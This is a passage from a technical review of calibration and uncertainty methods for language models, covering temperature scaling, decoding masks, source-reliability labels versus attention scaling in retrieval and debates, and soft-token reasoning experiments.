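| Verbalized confidence | 0.177 | 0.269 | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.201 |
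| Semantic entropy, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.244 | 0.493 | 0.364 | 0.465 | 0.409 |
| BaseCal-Proj | 0.039 | 0.249 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.034 |
| BaseCal-ReEval | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.187 | 0.296 | 0.038 |
| Temperature scaling with labels | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 0.031 |

Across all three models and five datasets, ReEval averaged 0.164 and Proj 0.186, against 0.287 for verbalized confidence. MMLU also allowed a comparison with DACA, an earlier method that fits a temperature to make the chat model's probabilities match the base model's on questions where both choose the same option. DACA reached 0.047 with Llama, close to BaseCal's result.

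Calibrating against the base model works much better on some datasets than on others. With Llama, the ECE on SQuAD was still about 0.3, which is severe miscalibration, and temperature scaling with labels did far better. Tan and colleagues argue that BaseCal transfers better. When they applied a correction from one free-form dataset to another, the ECE of temperature scaling rose by 0.089 on average, while that of Proj barely changed. But temperature scaling's average ECE on the four free-form datasets was only 0.063, so adding 0.089 gives about 0.15, which is still below Proj's 0.20.

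BaseCal-Proj is more interesting because it suggests that the chat model's last hidden state holds calibration information that its output layer does not use well. Proj scores an answer from that hidden state alone, without running the base model's layers. It applies a linear map and a different output layer, and the resulting confidences are much better calibrated. Tan and colleagues conclude that further training does not entirely destroy the information needed for calibration. However, the low ECE does not prove that Proj is better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, since lowering every confidence could also produce it. They also found that answers above a given confidence threshold were more accurate with Proj than with token probability, but lower confidences put fewer answers above the threshold, and that alone can raise their accuracy.

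### Weighting the logits by confidence in a document

The methods so far correct a probability after the model has chosen its answer. Changing the logits can also affect which answer it chooses, for example when retrieved documents contradict each other. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) changes the logits using two confidence scores for each document.

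To get the first score, software shows the model one document and asks whether it contains enough information to answer the question. The document confidence $q_i$ is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The second score, the token confidence $c_i$, changes with every token. Given only document $i$ and the answer so far, the model produces logits for the next token, and $c_i$ is one minus an entropy computed from the ten highest. The sum $s_i = q_i + c_i$ ranks the documents. The logits from the highest-ranked document ($z^{+}$) and the lowest-ranked one ($z^{-}$) then adjust the logits from the prompt with all documents:

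$$z = z^{\text{all}} + \epsilon\,(z^{+} - z^{-}), \qquad \epsilon = \min(1,\; s^{+} - s^{-})$$

Suppose a model has to give the percentage by which a shop reduced its food waste, and the candidate answers are "8" and "15". With all documents in the prompt, the logit for "15" is 0.5 higher, so "8" has a probability of 38%. With only the top document, the logit for "8" is 2 higher, and with only the bottom one, the logit for "15" is 1.5 higher. If $\epsilon$ is 0.8, the margin for "8" becomes −0.5 + 0.8 × (2 + 1.5) = 2.3, and its probability rises to 91%.

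Li, Khondaker and colleagues built a benchmark for such conflicts, with 568 questions about invented company facts. In its smaller version, each question comes with one correct document, one with a wrong answer, one with an outdated answer and two irrelevant ones. The method raised accuracy from 11.4% to 16.7% with Qwen3.5-2B and from 17.8% to 21.5% with Qwen3.5-9B. Across this benchmark and four standard question sets, it was the most accurate method in 28 of 30 settings, though it often gained less than one point on the standard sets.

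Most of the improvement came from document confidence. Without it, Qwen3.5-2B lost 6.3 points on the conflict benchmark, whereas removing token confidence made almost no difference. Token confidence may have had little effect partly because its formula uses the logits almost directly instead of their exponentials. If one token has a logit of 20 and the next nine have 10, the softmax gives the first token a probability over 99.9%, but $c_i$ is only about 0.02 higher than if all ten were tied at 10.

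The paper reports accuracy but no measure of calibration, and there is little reason to expect calibration to improve. No step compares the new probabilities with how often the answers are right. The 91% in the example comes from adding up differences between logits, and on a benchmark where accuracy stays below 22%, many such boosts must go to wrong answers. The document score is also only a rough proxy for reliability, because a document with a false figure still contains "enough information" to answer the question. A source's record of past errors could replace $q_i$ in the same formula, but this would need a separate experiment.

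Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, use the model's uncertainty to decide how closely a legal answer should follow its source. At each token they mix the model's distribution with one that copies words from the source:

$$p = \lambda\,p_{\text{model}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{copy}}, \qquad \lambda = \exp(-H/\log |V|)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. When there is no uncertainty, $\lambda$ is 1 and the model writes freely; when the distribution is flat, $\lambda$ is 0.37 and copying dominates. The method also smooths $\lambda$ over recent tokens. Its answers matched the references and the sources better than answers from earlier decoding methods did, especially in long texts. This evaluation, too, measured text quality but not calibration.

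### Output masks

An output mask removes tokens from the choice altogether, and several common masks use the model's uncertainty to decide how many. Top-k sampling does not: it always keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so it keeps more tokens when the distribution is flat. Min-p sampling keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. Epsilon sampling keeps every token above a fixed probability. Software then divides the probabilities of the kept set $A$ by their sum:

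$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j}$$

In the earlier example, the logits (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps the first two tokens, which add up to 0.91, and removes the third. Renormalizing raises the first two probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. If the original probabilities were calibrated, these are too high, and the third token now has a probability of zero although it is right 9% of the time. At temperature 2, the first two tokens add up to only 0.81, so the mask keeps all three.

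Renormalizing after masking gives correct probabilities only if the right token is certain to be among those kept. This is the case when a question has options A to D and the mask removes every other token, but not when the mask removes tokens only because the model gave them low probability, since those probabilities may be miscalibrated.

In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) tested whether the set of words kept by the cut-off $p$ contains the actual next word as often as it should, which is at least 90% of the time when $p = 0.9$. They ran OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and found that the set contained the next word less often than this. The models were overconfident at every level of entropy, especially where entropy was lowest.

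They then fitted the cut-off to data. At each position in a validation text, they added up the probabilities of all tokens at least as probable as the true one, which gives the smallest cut-off that would have kept the true token. The 90th percentile of these sums is a cut-off that keeps the true token 90% of the time on similar text. They fitted a separate cut-off for each of ten entropy levels. This calibrates how often the kept tokens include the true one, but their individual probabilities can still be wrong. At low entropy, even this calibration often fails because a single token may already have more than 90% of the probability. The fitted cut-offs made little difference to the quality of the generated text.

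Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, fitted masks to how often tokens were correct. They ran models over solved problems, grouped the predictions into ten levels by the top token's probability, and recorded how often the token at each rank was correct at each level. Their mask keeps only ranks that were correct at least 5% of the time. A variant fits a smooth curve that predicts a token's chance of being correct from its probability. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, they sampled 32 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and took the most common one. Accuracy was 38.6% without a mask and 47.1% with either fitted mask. Plain epsilon sampling, which removes tokens with a probability below a fixed threshold, reached 46.7% with a threshold of 5%, so fitting the mask to correctness added very little to the gain from removing unlikely tokens.

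That gain may depend on sampling having already harmed the output. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested masks on models from five families. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, six models that kept their accuracy gained at most 3.3 points from any mask, and nearly all the differences were within 3 points of zero. With only 50 questions per test, he could not rule out gains of up to 9 points. Other models lost accuracy as the temperature rose. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro between 0.7 and 1.3, mostly because its answers turned into incoherent text that ran to the length limit. In such cases, the best mask brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7.

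Masks and low temperatures keep long texts coherent, but they make the model fit human text less well. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of text written by base models with the models' log loss on human text, which should be equal in a calibrated model. In models of up to 72 billion parameters, the entropy was too high and grew as the text got longer. Lowering the temperature reduced the entropy but increased the log loss, because the model then gave less probability to things people do write. With a mask, the log loss becomes infinite if the human text contains a removed token. Cao and colleagues prove that the entropy can be corrected without increasing the log loss, given accurate predictions of how uncertain the rest of the text will be after each candidate token, but their procedure takes too much computation to use.

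### Corrected probabilities and what the model writes

Calibrating the probability of a short answer usually takes a temperature above 1, such as the 4.1 that Kumaran and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o, while long texts from base models need a temperature below 1. At a temperature of 1.3, six of the 13 models in La Rosa's tests had already lost at least 17 points on MMLU-Pro. It is therefore safer to apply a fitted temperature only to the recorded logits, after the model has written its answer. Tan and colleagues similarly use the projected hidden states only to compute a confidence score, while the chat model writes from its original hidden states.

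The benchmarks measure how closely the confidence score reported with each answer matches accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Software can use this score to withhold a doubtful answer or pass the question to a stronger model. But the score never enters the network, so the text stays the same. A model whose corrected probability has dropped from 95% to 60% will still write that it is 95% sure, and its later reasoning from that answer won't change either. To influence what the model writes or how it reasons, developers would have to feed the score back in, for example as a sentence in the prompt, a vector in the residual stream or a special confidence token that they train the model to use.

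Sampling at the fitted temperature changes the text, but not in a useful way. Suppose the tokens for the stated confidences "95%", "90%" and "60%" have logits 2, 1 and 0. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the average stated confidence from 91% to 87%. If the logits are the same for right and wrong answers, the average falls by the same amount for both.

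## Comparisons of reliability labels in the prompt with scaled attention and masks

A model often has to answer from documents or other models' answers that vary in reliability, and misleading text can make it confidently wrong. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) used a language model to rewrite the supporting passages of test questions to include plausible errors. Models that read the altered passages often gave wrong answers in nearly every sample, while their token-level uncertainty stayed low.

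Developers who know how reliable each source is can state this in the prompt and hope that the model takes it into account. They can also change the attention computation so that the model draws less on the weaker sources.

### Three ways to pass on a source's reliability

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the prompt contains three web pages. Page A has been right 30% of the time, page B 60% and page C 90%.

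Software can write a label next to each page, either a number or a word such as "low". With question $x$, documents $d_i$ and labels $c_i$, the prompt becomes

$$[x,\; c_1, d_1,\; c_2, d_2,\; c_3, d_3]$$

Reliability labels in the prompt are extra tokens, and no formula gives their effect. They help only if the model has learned to rely less on text that follows a phrase like "right 30% of the time".

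Attention scaling has an effect that can be calculated. Let $w_i$ be the attention weight on token $i$ and $r_i$ the reliability of the source that contains it. Software multiplies the two and then rescales the results so that the sources together keep their original share of the attention:

$$f_i = r_i w_i \cdot \frac{\sum_{k \in S} w_k}{\sum_{k \in S} r_k w_k}$$

Here $S$ is the set of all tokens in the sources. Tokens outside the sources, such as those in the question, keep their weights.

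An edited attention mask adds $\log r_i$ to the raw scores of the source tokens before the softmax, which gives

$$f_i = \frac{r_i w_i}{\sum_k r_k w_k}$$

This graded mask shifts some attention from the sources to the rest of the prompt, because the sum covers the whole prompt, with $r_k = 1$ outside the sources. A hard mask sets $r_i$ to zero for an unreliable source.

Suppose that, as the model writes its answer, half of the attention on the pages goes to the least reliable one. The shares before and after each change are:

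| | Page A (30%) | Page B (60%) | Page C (90%) | Rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Scaled attention | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Graded mask | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Hard mask on page A | 0 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

Page A starts with three times as much attention as page C and ends up level with it under scaling or a graded mask. The most reliable page still does not get the most attention, because the scores only change the shares that the model started with. (Random noise inside the network can change attention too, but that tests how stable the model's own answer is, not how reliable a source is.)

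### Text and scaled attention in debates

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) used such debates to compare confidence written in the prompt with scaled attention. Three copies debated for three rounds, and a majority vote decided the final answer. After each round, *DebUnc* computed an uncertainty $u_i$ for each answer, such as the mean entropy of its tokens.

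For the written version, the software took the inverse, $c_i = 1/u_i$, and scaled the results so that they averaged 5 over the $n$ agents:

$$s_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,(5n - 1) + \frac{1}{n}$$

It then rounded each value to a whole number from 1 to 10. For example, uncertainties of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 become confidence levels of 7, 4 and 4. The next prompt gave each of the other agents' answers with its confidence level. For attention scaling, $1/u_i$ replaced the reliability $r_i$. One version scaled only the other agents' answers, and another also scaled the agent's own previous answer.

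Yoffe and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on general knowledge (MMLU), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and random arithmetic problems. They drew 100 questions from each set and ran every test five times. They also tried ideal confidence values, which they took from the answer key. The average accuracies, with margins of error of one to two points, were:

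| Model and confidence signal | No signal | Text | Scaling, other agents only | Scaling, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, token entropy | 53% | 54% | 54% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B, ideal | 53% | 57% | 64% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B, token entropy | 63% | 63% | 63% | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B, ideal | 63% | 67% | 73% | 72% |

Yoffe and colleagues conclude that scaling attention works better than putting reliability labels in the prompt, but with token entropy the differences are about the size of the margins of error. Token entropy was a weak signal, with an average AUROC of about 0.63, so neither method could give the model much information about reliability.

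Scaling's clear advantage comes from the ideal values. The fairest comparison is with scaling only the other agents' answers, since the text also left out the agent's own confidence. Scaling was still ahead by seven points with Mistral and six with Llama. But the two signals differed greatly in strength. The text gave right answers a 10 and wrong ones a 1, while the attention factors were 1 and 0.00001. If only page C in the earlier example were right, those factors would raise its share from 0.10 to almost exactly 0.60 and leave the other two pages with practically nothing. Scaling therefore nearly deleted the wrong answers, while the text kept them with a low rating. A debate that left out the wrong answers would have shown how much of the advantage came from this difference.

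The method has two practical limits. It needs a model with open weights and code, because developers must change the attention computation. Information also leaks from earlier answers in the prompt into later ones, because the software scales attention only while the model writes, not while it processes the prompt. By the time scaling starts, the hidden states for the third agent's answer may already contain information from the second agent's answer, and scaling down attention to the second answer does not remove that information.

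Written scores also had little effect in a more recent test. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran debates among four agents on six benchmarks, using open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one condition, they appended an uncertainty score to each answer the agents read. The score was the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens, so a value of 0.123 corresponds to a typical token probability of 88%. The prompt included the measure's name but no explanation of how to interpret it.

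When every agent read all the answers, the scores changed average accuracy by −1.4 to +1.1 points, depending on the model. When each agent read only some of the answers, the range was −0.7 to +2.5 points. The study did not measure whether the agents' own confidence changed.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a filter that keeps only the more confident half of the answers. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy from 54.3% to 58.0% but lowered Llama3.1-8B's from 68.9% to 61.4%. A poor confidence score can do a lot of damage when a method forces the model to act on it, but does little harm when it is written in the prompt and has little effect on the model's output.

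### Written labels before and after fine-tuning

Models may ignore written labels because they have rarely seen any in training. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* with documents labelled high, medium or low credibility. A document's label depended on its relevance to the question, its age and the reliability of its source. A highly relevant article lost a level or more if it was out of date, and an unreliable source limited how high the label could be, however relevant the article was.

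They compared models with and without the labels, and then fine-tuned some of them to use labels. For the training data, they gave GPT-3.5 questions, labelled documents and the right answers, and it wrote explanations that referred to the documents' credibility. The models then learned to produce these explanations. A control model trained on the same questions without labels or explanations. The accuracies for LLaMA-2-7B were:

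| Test set | No labels | Labels | Fine-tuned without labels | Fine-tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 28.0% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 50.9% |
| 2WikiMHQA | 31.2% | 17.6% | 24.5% | 57.8% |
| MuSiQue | 16.0% | 14.0% | 27.0% | 34.0% |
| ASQA | 26.8% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 49.6% |
| RGB | 75.3% | 71.3% | 65.0% | 89.7% |
| EvolvingTempQA (outdated news) | 43.3% | 48.6% | 59.2% | 82.6% |
| NewsPollutedQA (fake news) | 17.9% | 21.3% | 32.9% | 44.2% |

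Before fine-tuning, the labels helped on four test sets and hurt on three. On the fake-news questions, which had four options and mostly false articles, the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, even with labels. With the labels, a June 2023 version of ChatGPT improved on six of the seven sets, and its accuracy on fake news rose from 23.1% to 40.8%.

Pan and colleagues also tried more precise labels, replacing the three levels with scores from 0 to 9, but accuracy fell in 12 of 16 comparisons across four models that had not been fine-tuned for labels. Instructions may matter more than precision. With a prompt to analyse each document's content and credibility, ChatGPT's accuracy on outdated news rose from 67.3% to 80.6%, close to the fine-tuned model's 82.6%. The prompt also included instructions to reason more in general, and there was no version without the labels, so it isn't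 clear whether the focus on credibility or the extra reasoning helped.

The fine-tuned model did far better than the control, but it had learned from explanations as well as labels, so this comparison doesn't show how much the labels contributed. In a more convincing test, Pan and colleagues kept the fine-tuned model and its documents fixed, and replaced the automatic labels with perfect ones that marked exactly the documents needed for the answer. Accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 34.0% to 62.6%, so the model must have been using the labels. On ASQA, the same change added less than one point.

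This suggests that the untuned model struggled with the labels because it failed to read them properly. The result concerns the reliability of documents, and training a model on confidence labels for its own answers is a separate task.

Deleting unreliable documents is a simpler alternative to labelling them. With ChatGPT, deletion worked better than labels on outdated news (76.9% against 67.3%) and worse on fake news (29.1% against 40.8%). The model cannot recover a deleted document, so a useful document wrongly labelled as unreliable is lost.

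### Scaling only some attention heads

A transformer layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own weights. Llama3-8B has 1,024 heads in total. Many of them have little to do with choosing between sources, so scaling all of them can disrupt the model.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, therefore looked for the heads that carry false information into the answer. They gave the model a question with one false document and several good ones, and recorded the probability $P_0$ of the wrong answer that the false document supports. They then blocked the false document in a single head $h$, left all other heads alone, and measured the probability $P_1$ of the same wrong answer. The difference is that head's effect:

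$$\text{IE}_h = P_0 - P_1$$

If blocking the document in one head lowers the wrong answer's probability from 60% to 57%, that head has an effect of 0.03. Deng and colleagues averaged each head's effect over 100 questions and ranked the heads, then used another 100 questions to decide how many of the top heads to change. Most heads had an effect close to zero.

In the chosen heads, the method multiplies attention by a rescaled reliability score and then normalizes over the whole prompt, like a graded mask:

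$$\bar r_i = \frac{r_i - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

The least reliable source always gets a score of 0, and the most reliable gets a score of 1. For the three web pages, the scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, so page A gets no attention and pages B and C get 0.17 each. Reliabilities of 90%, 93% and 95% would become 0, 0.6 and 1, so the method would block a page that is right 90% of the time.

The tests used four Wikipedia passages per question, each with a score of 10, and one fake news article with a score of 1, which GPT-3.5 wrote to support a wrong answer. On TriviaQA, the fake article cut the accuracy of Llama2-13B from 62.5% to 28.0%. Writing the scores in the prompt lowered it further, to 23.1%, while CrAM raised it to 59.9%. Written scores did help the newer Llama3-8B. The fake article cut its accuracy from 64.3% to 36.8%, but written scores raised it to 53.5% and CrAM raised it to 64.4%.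 Models newer than these may therefore have less need for attention scaling.

Choosing which heads to change mattered most for Llama3-8B, whose accuracy was only 51.5% when the method changed every head. For the other two models, changing every head lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 0.4 to 2.3 points.

With only two score values, CrAM completely blocks the fake article in the chosen heads, so it is natural to compare it with deleting the article. On TriviaQA, the three models scored 55.3%, 62.5% and 64.3% when deletion left only the four good passages. They scored 52.9%, 59.9% and 64.4% with CrAM, which was therefore no better overall. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, CrAM beat deletion by 1.5 to 4.7 points. Deng and colleagues suggest that some fake articles included the right answer in a statement that it was wrong, and that the models could still pick up the answer.

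In a less favourable setting, where GPT-3.5 estimated the credibility scores, CrAM was 1.4 to 4.5 points more accurate than deleting the documents below a threshold, across both question sets and all three models. Most of the improvement over doing nothing therefore comes from preventing bad documents from influencing the answer, and graded attention adds a little when the scores are uncertain.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

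So far the scores have come from an answer key, a label or another model. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, estimated them from how well the documents agree with each other. An embedding model turns each document into a vector that represents its meaning. The method assumes that each vector equals the vector of an unseen true document plus an independent error. If $e_i$ is the expected squared error of document $i$, the expected squared distance between two documents is then the sum of their errors:

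$$\delta_{ij} = e_i + e_j$$

Three documents give three such equations, and solving them gives

$$e_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\delta_{ij} + \delta_{ik} - \delta_{jk})$$

The credibility of page $i$ is $1/e_i$, where $e_i$ is the page's error. Suppose the squared distance is 5 between pages A and B, 5 between A and C, and 2 between B and C. Page A then has an error of (5 + 5 − 2)/2 = 4, so its credibility is 0.25. Pages B and C each have an error of 1 and a credibility of 1.

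The calculation measures agreement, which is a useful guide to reliability only if the documents make independent errors. If pages A and B had copied the same false date from a third site, the method would give them high scores and page C, the only correct page, a low one. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable. As they replaced the correct answers with false ones in a larger share of the documents, the false documents became harder to tell apart from the good ones.

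One version uses the scores to edit the attention mask, multiplying the attention on each document by its score and by a constant that keeps the total attention the same. The other writes "low", "medium" or "high" next to each document. It runs the language model once for each of several embedding models, since each gives different scores, and keeps the answer that agrees best with the others.

Here the text version beat the edited mask in 15 of 18 comparisons, across three models and six measures of answer quality. On Natural Questions, Mistral 7B scored 59.7% without scores, 61.4% with the mask and 64.3% with text. But the text version chose among several answers, which can raise accuracy even if the labels do nothing. Its accuracy rose as Adila and colleagues added embedding models, which gave it more answers to choose from, while the mask version showed no significant gain. The result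 therefore doesn't show that written labels work better than an edited mask. DebUnc's results with ideal values likewise don't show that scaling works better than written labels.

The two approaches can also be combined. With a prompt that asked for an explanation of each document's relevance, Mistral 7B scored 57.9% on Natural Questions, and adding the edited mask raised this to 80.9%. But Gemma 7B did worse with the combination than with the mask alone on two of the four short-answer sets.

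### Whether confidence changes as it should

All of these studies of documents and debates measured the quality of the answers, and none measured calibration. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, did measure confidence, although their signal described the whole prompt rather than separate sources. They gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and added warnings of increasing strength. The mildest noted that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest said that the information "may be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis" and asked the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. The questions, the options and the correct answers stayed the same. The results without a warning and with the strongest one were:

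| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 0.040 → 0.048 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 0.119 → 0.079 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 0.193 → 0.176 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 0.171 → 0.148 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 0.489 → 0.473 |

Confidence fell by only one to four points when the prompt included warnings. The questions had lost no information and accuracy barely changed, so a well-calibrated model should have kept about the same confidence. Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude from the small fall that the models fail to take in the warnings, but calibration gives no reason to expect a larger one. Four of the models were already overconfident, and the fall brought their confidence slightly closer to their accuracy. GPT-5 was already a little underconfident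 and became more so.

The warnings did reduce how often GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer with high confidence, from 24.8% of its answers to 16.2%. This drop is larger than the average confidence suggests, probably because many of the model's answers were just above the cut-off for high confidence.

A second experiment changed the questions themselves, replacing the right option with one stating that there was not enough information to determine the answer. The models chose this option only 16% to 38% of the time. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%, though it chose the option for only 19% of questions, and LLaMA-3-8B's confidence rose to about 97%. These are serious failures, but the new option was not quite accurate, because the questions still contained enough information and the right answer was missing from the list.

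A better test of a written reliability label would vary both the label and the source's true reliability. Some pages would be accurately labeled "right 60% of the time" and others "right 90% of the time". If the model relied only on these pages, its confidence should be about 60% in the first case and 90% in the second.

Attention scaling would have trouble passing that test, because its formula discards the overall level of reliability. If every $r_i$ is multiplied by the same number, that number cancels out. So pages that are right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time get the same attention as pages that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, although an answer based on the second group deserves much less confidence. With a single page, scaling has no effect.

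A graded mask keeps some of this information. If a page has 0.60 of the attention and is right 60% of the time, the mask multiplies its weight by 0.60, which lowers its share to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.40) = 0.47. But nothing in the later layers turns that share into a 60% probability for the page's answer. The model may state the date as confidently as it would without the mask, because the page is still the only source that gives one.

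Scaling attention also does not require the model to understand reliability. The formula reduces attention to a source according to its score, whether that score comes from a record of past errors or is random. An improvement in accuracy therefore shows that the scores were informative and that attention was an effective place to apply them. Written labels test the model more strictly, because they work only if it has learned what they mean. Pan and colleagues' experiment with perfect labels shows that fine-tuning can teach this well enough to improve answers, but they did not test whether the model's confidence also followed the labels.

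## Substitution experiments with blended token embeddings

A soft token puts the probabilities directly into the input vector, unlike a written label. To test whether a network uses them, researchers can run the same step once with the blended vector and once with the embedding of a single ordinary token, then compare the outputs. If the outputs match, the other candidates in the blend made no difference.

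### The Soft Thinking procedure

A reasoning model normally samples one token at each step and receives that token's embedding as its next input. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces this embedding at every reasoning step with a soft token, $\sum_k p_k E_k$, which weights each candidate's embedding $E_k$ by its probability $p_k$. The method, which needs no training, keeps only the most probable candidates (10 or 15 worked best) and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. When the marker that ends the reasoning becomes the most probable token, the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

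The models were not trained on blended embeddings, so a long run of them can lead to endless repetition. Zhang and colleagues added a rule that ends the reasoning early once the entropy of the next-token probabilities has stayed below a threshold for a set number of steps. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, QwQ-32B scored 83.3% with this rule and 73.3% without it.

Across three open models, Soft Thinking raised average accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points on mathematics and science and by 0.5 to 0.9 points on programming, and it shortened the reasoning. These gains are probably overstated, because Zhang and colleagues tried several settings of the stopping rule and reported the best results.

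They also tried a plain average of the embeddings of the five most probable tokens, which cut QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 to 6.7%. So the wrong weights can ruin the reasoning. This doesn't show that the right weights convey uncertainty, because one token usually gets nearly all of the weight when they are used.

### Averaging, multiplying or following one candidate

If a soft token means "one of these tokens, with these probabilities", probability theory determines what the model should predict next. The correct prediction is the average of the predictions that each candidate would have produced, weighted by the candidates' probabilities:

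$$P(y) = \sum_k p_k\,P(y \mid k)$$

Suppose a text begins "The office is in", continues with a soft token that is half "Paris" and half "Rome", and then has "a city in". After "Paris", the model would give "France" a probability of 0.70, "Italy" 0.01 and "Europe" 0.29. After "Rome", the first two numbers would be swapped. A network could combine these predictions in several ways:

| Use of the blend | "France" | "Italy" | "Europe" | Average log loss |
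|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Multiplying | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 1.34 |
| Following "Paris" only | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 2.12 |

Multiplying here means raising each prediction to the power of its weight, taking the product and rescaling the results to sum to one:

$$P(y) \propto \prod_k P(y \mid k)^{p_k}$$

Before rescaling, this gives $\sqrt{0.29 \times 0.29} = 0.29$ for "Europe" and $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.01} = 0.084$ for each country. Multiplying favours words that are reasonably likely under both candidates over words that are very unlikely under either one.

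The log losses are calculated assuming that the office is equally likely to be in either city and that both separate predictions are calibrated. Averaging the two predictions then gives a calibrated prediction. A network that follows only "Paris" gives "France" a probability of 70%, although "France" is correct 36% of the time. A network that multiplies the predictions gives "Europe" 63%, although "Europe" is correct 29% of the time.

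Zhang and colleagues argue that Soft Thinking approximates the average of the predictions from the individual candidate tokens. Their derivation treats the prediction as a linear function of the input, which makes the prediction from the blended embedding equal to that average. Applied at every step, this would replace a sum over exponentially many reasoning paths with one pass through the network. The approximation is good when one candidate has nearly all the probability or when all candidates lead to the same prediction, but a soft token also adds the least in those cases.

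Even a very simple network would not produce the average. Suppose that everything up to the logits were linear, and let $z_k(y)$ be the logit of token $y$ when candidate $k$ is the only input. The blend would then produce the weighted average of the logits, and the softmax would turn it into

$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_k p_k z_k(y)\Bigr) = \prod_k \exp\bigl(z_k(y)\bigr)^{p_k}$$

before rescaling, which is the multiplied prediction. To produce the average, a network would have to process the candidates separately and combine their probabilities at the end, or learn an equivalent computation.

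A sequence of soft tokens also does not specify which alternatives belong together. If a blend of "Paris" and "Rome" is followed by a blend of "France" and "Italy", the two vectors do not encode that Paris goes with France. The network has to infer the pairing from associations it learned in training.

### Which candidate a frozen model follows

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested what models do with soft tokens when their weights are frozen, meaning that no further training has prepared them for such inputs. They ran QwQ-32B with Soft Thinking on two years of AIME problems and collected nearly a million reasoning steps. At each step they computed the next-token probabilities three times: from the soft token, from its most probable candidate alone and from its second candidate alone. They compared the results using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

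$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

where $D(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{M(y)}$. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 for distributions that share no outcomes. In the office example, it is 0.44 between the "Paris" and "Rome" predictions and 0.06 between the averaged and multiplied ones.

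The divergence between the soft token's prediction and its first candidate's was close to zero at most steps, while the divergence from the second candidate's was often near the maximum. This is weaker evidence against averaging than it seems, because if the first candidate has 99% of the weight, even a perfect average of the two predictions would be almost identical to the first candidate's.

A second test avoids this problem. Wu and colleagues picked steps at which the first two candidates led to very different predictions, and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to the hidden states of earlier layers, to list the highest-scoring tokens at each layer. In the first two or three layers, the lists from the soft token increasingly overlapped with those from both candidates. In later layers, the overlap with the first candidate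 rose to 100% and the overlap with the second fell. A network that averaged the two candidates would have kept the top tokens of both, since a weight of 0.4 is substantial.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models follow a single line of reasoning. Each step mostly continues from the most probable token, so Soft Thinking comes to resemble greedy decoding, which always picks that token. The reasoning text was indeed more similar to greedy text than ordinary sampled text was. Average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming also suffered:

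| Model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
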